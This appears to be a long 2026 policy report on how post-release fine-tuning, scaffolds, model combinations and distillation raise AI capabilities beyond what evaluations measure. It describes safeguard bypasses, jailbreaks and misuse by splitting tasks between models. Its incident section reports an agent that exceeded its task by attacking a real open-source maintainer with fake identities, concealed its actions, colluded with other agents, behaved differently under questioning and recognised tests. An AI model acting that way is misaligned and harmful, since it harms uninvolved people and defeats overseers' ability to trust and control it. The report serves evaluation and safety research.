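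Giving GLM-5.2 more time in testing would not have been enough to predict GLM-5.3's result on ExploitGym. Tripling the time limit raised GLM-5.2's total only from 29 tasks to 39, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 within the shorter limit. This suggests that further training created new ability rather than bringing out ability GLM-5.2 already had. But the published figures come from single attempts at each task, so we can't tell whether GLM-5.2 would have solved many more if it had tried each one hundreds of times.

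Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them.

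OpenAI's cyber training of gpt-oss concentrated on security puzzles, and the model kept failing because its general skills were weak. Z.ai's post-training, by contrast, also made GLM-5.3 much better at programming and long tasks, which are useful for building exploits. This may explain much of the difference in results, but the models differ in other ways too. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, several times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and its model card gives no figure for post-training compute. Even so, the gpt-oss result can't support a general rule that further training adds little to cyber ability.

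### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, assessed both versions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) rated that model's cyber capabilities as level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

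In tests Anthropic published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic had therefore given only trusted defenders access to it. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored nearly as high.

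Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and given selected security partners early access. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques that required no fine-tuning still got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that its own safeguards work better, but the capability findings don't depend on Anthropic alone. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct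 answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also broke instructions in separate evaluations.

Z.ai produced this increase by training its own model, so it isn't evidence that an outsider has taken published weights and made them this much more dangerous. An outsider starting from GLM-5.2 would have needed suitable practice environments, expertise in reinforcement learning and a lot of computing power. The attacker imagined in the gpt-oss study would have had some of these, but nobody outside Z.ai has demonstrated a comparable gain.

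The case does establish that a base model can support far more dangerous ability than its first release displays. CAISI's July assessment described GLM-5.2, and within two months the same base model was the basis of a system more than twice as good at building exploits. A law that treated the two as one model because they share a base would have relied on an outdated test.

### Filtering the training data

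Developers who publish weights can try to make dangerous abilities harder to add. One approach is to remove hazardous text from the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. A step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

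A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant text with the question, their models could answer effectively. Filtering therefore protects less well when a scaffold lets the model search the web. It may still help if a model that lacks knowledge of biology is worse at finding and judging sources, as a person would be, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

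Filtering the training data didn't noticeably reduce gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. OpenAI had reused the filters for hazardous material from its earlier GPT-4o model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as one would expect from its general ability.

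This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears, because the comparison only halved the biology data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the dangerous topic altogether. A model trained on half as many documents about a subject can still learn a lot about it. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details. They add that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

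According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. It has done less to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language, or to remove knowledge of narrower scientific topics. They consider its value for cybersecurity an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. GLM-5.3's exploit scores rose together with its programming scores, so a filter strong enough to prevent the rise in exploit scores might well have lowered its programming scores too.

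### Training models to resist tampering

After pre-training, a developer can also use unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from the weights. Other forms of tamper-resistant training expose the model to simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning has less effect.

Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Independent testers get much worse results. Casper and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best methods within dozens of steps, and they report that the longest any method has lasted in independent tests is several hundred steps. Models that resist for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

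Filtering has therefore withstood more than ten times as many training steps as these methods, on models much smaller than those at the frontier. However, the number of steps is a poor guide to how much time and money an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training text could be a greater obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker down.

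Developers can combine defences, since each has a different weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning techniques stopped a model from using dangerous text supplied with a question, which filtering alone could not do. But fine-tuning could undo those techniques, and no known method stops someone who can both alter the weights and supply the missing information.

### Few developers publish tampering evaluations

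Most developers of frontier open-weight models do not report tampering evaluations, which test a model after someone has deliberately altered it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Z.ai's card for *GLM-5.3* lists the model's cyber scores but no tampering evaluation.

Testers also lack a standard procedure. The result of an attack depends on its training data, the number of steps and how far each step moves the weights. A defence that holds against one combination may fail against another, and trying them all would cost too much. Researchers disagree about whether to measure an attacker's effort in steps, tokens, computing or money.

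Most tests of tamper resistance also cover only fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including deleting some of its weights, storing them less precisely, merging it with another model and distilling it. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that withstand whichever attack the evaluators try.

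## How scaffolds, tools and larger budgets change what a model achieves

Anyone who can send requests to a model can build a scaffold, which is a program written around the model. Unlike fine-tuning, this requires neither the model's weights nor a developer's fine-tuning service. The scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, but the resulting system may complete tasks that the model failed when the developer tested it.

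### The parts of a scaffold

Most agent scaffolds run a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Researchers call this simple design ReAct and often use it as a baseline.

Tools determine which actions a model can take. With a command line and a file system, it can run the code it has written, read any error message and try again. Memory matters on long tasks because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of its work grows too long, many scaffolds replace it with a summary, a step called compaction.

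Some scaffolds also make the model write a plan before it acts, or have a second copy of the model check the work. Others retry after a failure and keep the best attempt. These steps use more of the budget.

Retries alone can greatly increase a model's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Someone still has to recognise the attempt that worked, which is easy for a software exploit but much harder for a laboratory protocol.

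### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five types of technique that people apply after a model's initial training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating new training data. These techniques help with different tasks, so their raw gains are hard to compare. The paper therefore proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match a technique's improvement.

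Suppose that ten times more training compute adds 10 points to a test score, and a scaffold adds 7. If the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, the scaffold is worth seven-tenths of such an increase:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(7 ÷ 10) ≈ 5

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers warned that governing these techniques may be difficult because so many people could apply them to a frontier model.

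These figures come from published results on models now at least three years old, and the team ran no experiments of its own. The unit also depends on the test, so a gain measured on one test doesn't carry over to another. If tenfold compute added only 5 points in the example above, the same scaffold would have a gain of 10^(7 ÷ 5), or about 25.

### Comparisons on programming and general tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of the problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, one of the largest reported gaps. Starace (2026) reports these figures in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, taking them from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which used one simple scaffold for the low-elicitation results and other teams' public leaderboard entries for the high-elicitation results.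 Those teams chose their own set-ups, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the scaffold produced the gap.

The same paper forecast that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 in strong scaffolds, but not until January 2028 in the simple one. If so, a tester who used the simple scaffold would see this level of ability almost two years late. For Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag security challenges, the forecast delay was only six months.

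Starace ran a more controlled experiment on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models tried the same 139 questions up to three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model took the roles of planner, actor and reviewer in turn. In the third, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out in a fresh session.

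The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A software fault broke many runs of the Anthropic models in the two structured scaffolds, so the gaps for those models depend on whether the broken runs count as failures.

| Model | Easier questions, broken runs excluded | Harder questions, broken runs count as failures | Harder questions, broken runs excluded |
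|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Anthropic models, the prediction held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer.

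Some of that 28-point difference may come from the tools. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did similarly well in both structured scaffolds, as one would expect if the tools were responsible. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A written plan may partly replace that reasoning, and if so, the structured scaffolds would help less in ordinary use.

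Planning did not always help. Haiku, the weakest model, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly when it had to plan first, 23 points lower than with its best scaffold. The benefit of structure was clearer in runs that hit a tool error. On the harder questions, these runs still reached a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, compared with 57% with the scaffold that had a reviewer and 51% with the one that planned first.

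### When elaborate scaffolds add nothing

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, added the parts of a scaffold one at a time. Their main test, MLE-bench, uses past machine-learning competitions. The agent builds a predictive model and earns a medal if it does well enough against the human entrants. Unless stated otherwise, their agents ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

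They first compared two tool setups. In one, the model wrote a complete program as text, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error message. In the other, the model had direct access to the files and a command line. Direct access improved results more than anything else they tested, and even the smaller Gemma 4 benefited.

Next they had the agent make repeated attempts over 24 hours and compared four rules for choosing which earlier attempt to build on. No rule was significantly better than another. The gap between the attempt the agent submitted and its best one was largest, at 6.8 percentile points, when it started afresh each time. The agent had produced a better answer but failed to pick it because it checked its attempts imperfectly.

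The researchers then removed the search rules and let one agent work in a single session for the full 24 hours, with a short prompt to continue whenever it stopped. This plain set-up, which they named Malena, won more medals than any of the four rules. They also tried adding more copies of the same model, on a subset of 14 competitions:

| Set-up | Share of runs that earned a medal |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
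| One agent that can delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% |
| Three agents that can message one another | 33.3% |

Only the fall with messaging is too large to be a likely result of chance. The three agents shared one machine, so they may have slowed one another down. (Systems that combine different models raise separate questions, because one model may have abilities another lacks.)

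Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. With GLM-5.2, Malena earned a medal in 62.5% of runs, and the best of the other four did so in 47.1%. None of the four significantly outperformed Malena with any strong model. An elaborate scaffold averaged higher than Malena only with Gemma 4 31B, and that difference was within the margin of error.

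The researchers acknowledge that they may have tuned their own set-up more carefully than the others. They also gave every scaffold the same hardware and time, but did not equalize spending. Model calls for Malena, the simple scaffold, cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for another scaffold, because its single long session resends its whole history to the model at every step.

### Whether training makes scaffolds unnecessary

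Brilliantov and colleagues think that training has absorbed much of what scaffolds used to provide. Developers now train models to use tools and work through long coding sessions. In the records of Malena's runs, they found the agent doing what older scaffolds had forced models to do, such as trying unusual methods, reusing earlier work and concentrating on performance towards the end. They also cite a study by Sghaier and colleagues of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds, which found no significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same. That is a large change from the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

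By contrast, Starace found that Opus 4.7 gained more from structured scaffolds on hard questions than weaker models did. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, also treats its published figures as lower bounds. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less tuning for the rest.

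The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate orchestration (the rules for when a model plans, searches or delegates) from tools. Brilliantov and colleagues found that giving a strong model a command line helped greatly, and that orchestration added little after that. Starace changed both at once. The best interpretation for now is that orchestration is becoming less useful for strong models, at least in programming and machine learning, while access to the right tools still matters a great deal.

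The effect of a larger budget varies by task. In the machine-learning competitions, scores levelled off after 5 to 10 hours, with only occasional jumps later. Tripling GLM-5.2's time on ExploitGym raised its total by only a third. But OpenAI estimates that gpt-oss would need hundreds of tries per challenge to solve most of the professional security set, so some abilities may appear only at budgets far larger than an ordinary test allows.

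A simple agent with a command line and a long session may give evaluators results close to those of a more elaborate scaffold using the same strong model. But they can't assume this for weaker models or other kinds of task, and they can't rule out that someone will invent a better scaffold after release.

### Scaffolds and safety scores

A scaffold could also change whether a model behaves safely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested this with six models and 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct, one in which a critic reviews the first answer, and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

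Average safety fell by 0.8 percentage points with either ReAct or the critic, which is within the 2-point margin that the study had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered safety by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer in 14.

Map-reduce often removed the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the model answered without seeing them. A separate experiment put the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In the open-ended form, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, while accuracy on a general knowledge test was 9.2 points lower. With the format held constant, a scaffold that showed three copies of the model the whole question made almost no difference. Of 1,100 open-ended answers, 837 were safe or correct with this scaffold and 843 without it.

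The question format therefore mattered more than most scaffolding. Some of its effect may come from the scoring, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Format also doesn't fully explain the fall under map-reduce, since open-ended questions raised the scores for bias and sycophancy.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer could not have predicted either change from the average, so the study recommends testing each configuration separately.

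These results are weak evidence about powerful agents. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over its own prompt, and it used a tool in about a quarter of runs. It could not contact anyone or change anything outside the test.

### What happened when a test agent had internet access

In July 2026, UK AISI ran agents with much wider permissions. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on simulated networks. The institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The public could not buy the models in this configuration.

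In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

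The compliance rate would not have captured this behaviour, because nobody had asked the agent to attack outsiders. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, and in some runs the prompt had wrongly indicated that no solution existed within the rules. But it also went outside the task when its instructions were correct. UK AISI had not explicitly forbidden such use of the internet, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

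UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) introduced a follow-up study of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In that study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access, using an AI model to simulate replies from tools and websites. They paused the agent just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

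Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 such edits. But when the researchers questioned it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A test that relied on direct questions would therefore have made the model look far safer than it was as an agent. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited the attack worked much better than the edits, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

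Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. In its recorded reasoning, Mythos 5 mostly attributed holding back to practical barriers, such as a blocked email connection or a test for human users that stopped it from opening an account. Wider permissions would have removed some of those barriers and could well have raised its attack rate.

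These rates are uncertain because models may act differently when they detect a simulation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also identified the scenarios as safety tests more often. The researchers therefore could not tell how much the models' behaviour had really improved.

Telling an agent to stay off the internet is also a weaker safeguard than disconnecting it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that stricter instructions against internet use reduced the model's unsanctioned actions but did not eliminate them. In a separate group of four incidents, Anthropic found that an evaluation partner had told Claude models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected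 them.

In its own tests, UK AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

### Evaluation practices that narrow the gap

Testing a model in more than one scaffold is an easy first step. Starace argues that even one alternative would show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. The results on machine-learning tasks suggest starting with a plain agent that has a command line and plenty of time, then trying a more structured design. Starace also cites research by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds, in which models kept roughly the same ranking when the scaffold changed, but their scores became harder to predict. A single scaffold may therefore be enough to compare two models, but not to decide whether one has crossed a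 fixed danger threshold.

A budget curve plots the score against the tokens, time or attempts allowed. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has established only a minimum for what the model can achieve. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can rise again, as the occasional late jumps in the machine-learning runs show.

Evaluators also need to repeat their tests. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of UK AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. If its true success rate on the harder network was 30%, a single attempt would have failed 70% of the time, and three attempts would all have failed 34% of the time. Rare misbehaviour takes far more runs to find. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of the simulated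 runs, and an evaluator would need about 1,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that rare at least once.

Repeating evaluations over time also matters, because tools and scaffolds improve after a model's release. No model had beaten the harder of those two networks until UK AISI tested this version, a month after Anthropic first announced Mythos Preview.

A scaffold used to test behaviour should resemble real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), none of the tested models could reliably tell the scaffold's records from real deployment data. This makes good behaviour in a test more informative, provided newer models can't tell the difference either.

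None of these steps can reveal what a future scaffold will add, so developers should also act before a score reaches the danger threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend such a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer could base the size of the margin on measured differences between scaffolds and budgets. For example, if stronger safeguards become necessary at a score of 70% and better scaffolds have typically added 15 points, the developer would introduce the safeguards at 55%. Stelling and colleagues found little sign of such rigour in the twelve safety policies they reviewed, whose median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A policy combining the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 39%.

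## How several models together exceed each one alone

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, but two different models may not. One may comply with requests that the other refuses, or solve problems that the other cannot. Training one model on the other's answers may also make it more capable. Testing each model alone can miss these effects.

### Splitting a harmful task

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. For example, a strong model that refuses harmful requests can write a working file-upload feature for a website, which takes skill but is harmless. A weak model that complies with harmful requests can then add a security flaw to the finished code, which is easier. The strong model's safeguards don't fail, because it never receives a harmful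 request.

The argument holds only if the task splits in this way and the attacker or the weak model finds the split. The strong model must answer the harmless parts, and the weak model must be willing and able to do the rest. The attacker must also either lack the skill for the harmful part or want to automate it, since a programmer who can insert the flaw by hand needs only the strong model.

Jones and colleagues tested four kinds of task: producing flawed code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. A person decided how to split the first two, and the weak model did so for the other two. The table gives success rates for all but the tweets.

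| Task | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus, 0% | Llama 2 70B, 2% | 43% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus, 0% | Mistral 7B, 24% | 50% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus, 2% | Mixtral 8x7B, 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3, 0% | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2% | 30% |

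In one experiment, models wrote tweets meant to make simulated Twitter users think less of a politician. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B together did 5% better than either alone when the tweets had to sway one user, and 33% better when they had to sway two users at once.

Splitting the task achieved little when one model did both parts: Llama 2 70B alone produced flawed code that met the requirements only 3% of the time. The gain also depended on which model Opus helped. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25% of the flawed-code tasks by itself and only 31% with Opus's help. In general, success rose with the ability of both models.

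GPT-4 judged the code and scripts and also simulated the Twitter users, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 43%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are far less serious than the severe harms that frontier evaluations test for.

### The same effect on newer models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, ran a similar test with newer models and harder questions. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused, but that strong models without such refusals could answer. The weak partner was Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

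| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combined with the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Combining models made the most difference with GPT-5, which refused most consistently. GPT-5 answered almost none of the original questions but 48% of the harmless-looking pieces they were split into. Combining models added little with o3-mini, which usually answered the original questions anyway. Making a model harder to jailbreak may therefore make splitting questions the attacker's better option.

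Comparing 51% with 1% overstates the GPT-5 result, because an attacker who has the weak model can already score close to what guessing would give, about 25% with four options per question. The question set is also small, and the researchers counted an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, without asking experts.

A control experiment supports Jones and colleagues' explanation that combining the models helped only because it avoided refusals. When the strong model was willing to answer a question, splitting the question up and passing the pieces through a weak model lowered accuracy.

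### Complementary skill

Two models together can also outperform either one alone when neither refuses anything, because they solve different problems. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a simulated system. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse overall than GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, but approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two models' results in each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7.

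Each model could use up to 25 million tokens per scenario, so the pair also had twice Opus's budget. Lebovic considers this fair because money usually limits real users more than tokens do, and one full run cost $3.57 with V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus. That reasoning works for an attacker comparing prices, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the differences between the models, because a second run of GLM 5.1 might also have solved more scenarios.

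Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 55, and that 40 of these are the same tasks. The pair covers:

60 + 55 − 40 = 75 tasks

If A alone solves 68 tasks with a doubled budget, then 8 of the 15 additional tasks come from the larger budget and 7 come from combining the models.

The more the tasks the two models can solve overlap, the less the second model adds. If A could solve every task that B could, the pair would cover only 60 tasks. If the two models' failures were unrelated, it would cover about 82, since the chance that both fail would be 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. In practice, tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others too, so a tester who assumed unrelated failures would usually overestimate the pair.

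With only ten scenarios, one lucky run can noticeably change the total, so Lebovic's result is better evidence that current models' skills complement each other than of how much they do. The models did not cooperate. A system that passed partial findings from one to the other might do better, or it might do worse, as the copies of GLM-5.2 that exchanged messages did.

### Learning from a safeguarded model's answers

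An attacker who splits tasks between a weaker and a stronger model needs the stronger one every time. Distillation, which trains the weaker model on the stronger one's answers, can remove that dependence because the weaker model keeps what it learns.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether harmless answers from a safeguarded model could make an open-weight model more dangerous. They used a strong model's answers to harmless chemistry questions to fine-tune open-weight models that no longer refused requests. They then gave the tuned models eight tasks about producing or handling chemical weapons, though none of the training examples had concerned weapons.

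Their measure is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

share recovered = (tuned score − original score) ÷ (strong model's score − original score)

If the open-weight model scores 1.0 before training and 1.8 after it, and the strong model scores 3.0 with its safeguards bypassed, the training has recovered 0.8 of the original 2.0-point gap, or 40%.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 25%. Fine-tuning on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers helped little or lowered scores. Fine-tuning on answers about more distant subjects, such as biology, also helped much less, although the style of those answers was similar. The models had therefore learned some chemistry from the stronger model, not just its writing style.

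When the researchers used answers from the newer Claude Opus 4, the same Llama model closed 71% of its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta could not have measured this before releasing Llama 3.3 in December 2024, because Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. An open-weight model can become more dangerous as other companies' models improve, without any further work by its developer.

Safeguards that refused harmful requests still cut the gain by about a third. In a direct comparison, training on harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap, while training on harmless ones recovered 34%. Filtering harmless requests too would block many legitimate questions. A version of Claude with strict classifiers refused 99.9% of the original harmless questions, including very basic chemistry. The researchers then wrote a different set of harmless questions, which got through often enough to produce about the same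 gain as an unguarded model's answers.

These percentages measure the quality of written instructions that nobody tried in a laboratory, so recovering 39% of the gap does not mean a model is 39% of the way to enabling a weapon. Another AI model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers. Chemical weapons experts agreed with its preferences 88% of the time, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, and a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure.

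Distillation also doesn't work equally well for every skill. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions to security challenges, gpt-oss's score rose by no more than four points. The skills needed to carry out a long attack may be harder to teach through examples than knowledge of chemistry.

### The 2026 distillation allegations

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but object when competitors distil them without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

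The US government made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could strip away the guardrails that keep answers ideologically neutral and truthful. He was not referring to guardrails against weapons or hacking.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is central to their AI development. Two days later, Anthropic published its own figures, which attributed over 151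 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Stan points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had answered the specific claims about each firm.

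The agencies place DeepSeek's activity between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it distilled includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025.

Independent evidence confirms the practice but not its alleged scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

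The allegations mostly concern general skills such as programming and reasoning, so they are not direct evidence that anyone has transferred a dangerous ability. But they are relevant to the jump in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The agencies say Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus models by mid-2026. If so, those models' answers may have contributed to GLM-5.3's post-training gains, but the accusation doesn't establish how much.

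### What each provider can see

A provider that sees only harmless requests has little reason to refuse them. Each route leaves a different part of the activity in view.

| Route | What the strong model's provider sees | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task splitting | Harmless pieces of the task | The harmful part and the final assembly |
| Distillation | Harmless questions, perhaps in unusual numbers | Training and use of the other model |
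| Combining open-weight models on a private machine | Nothing | Everything |

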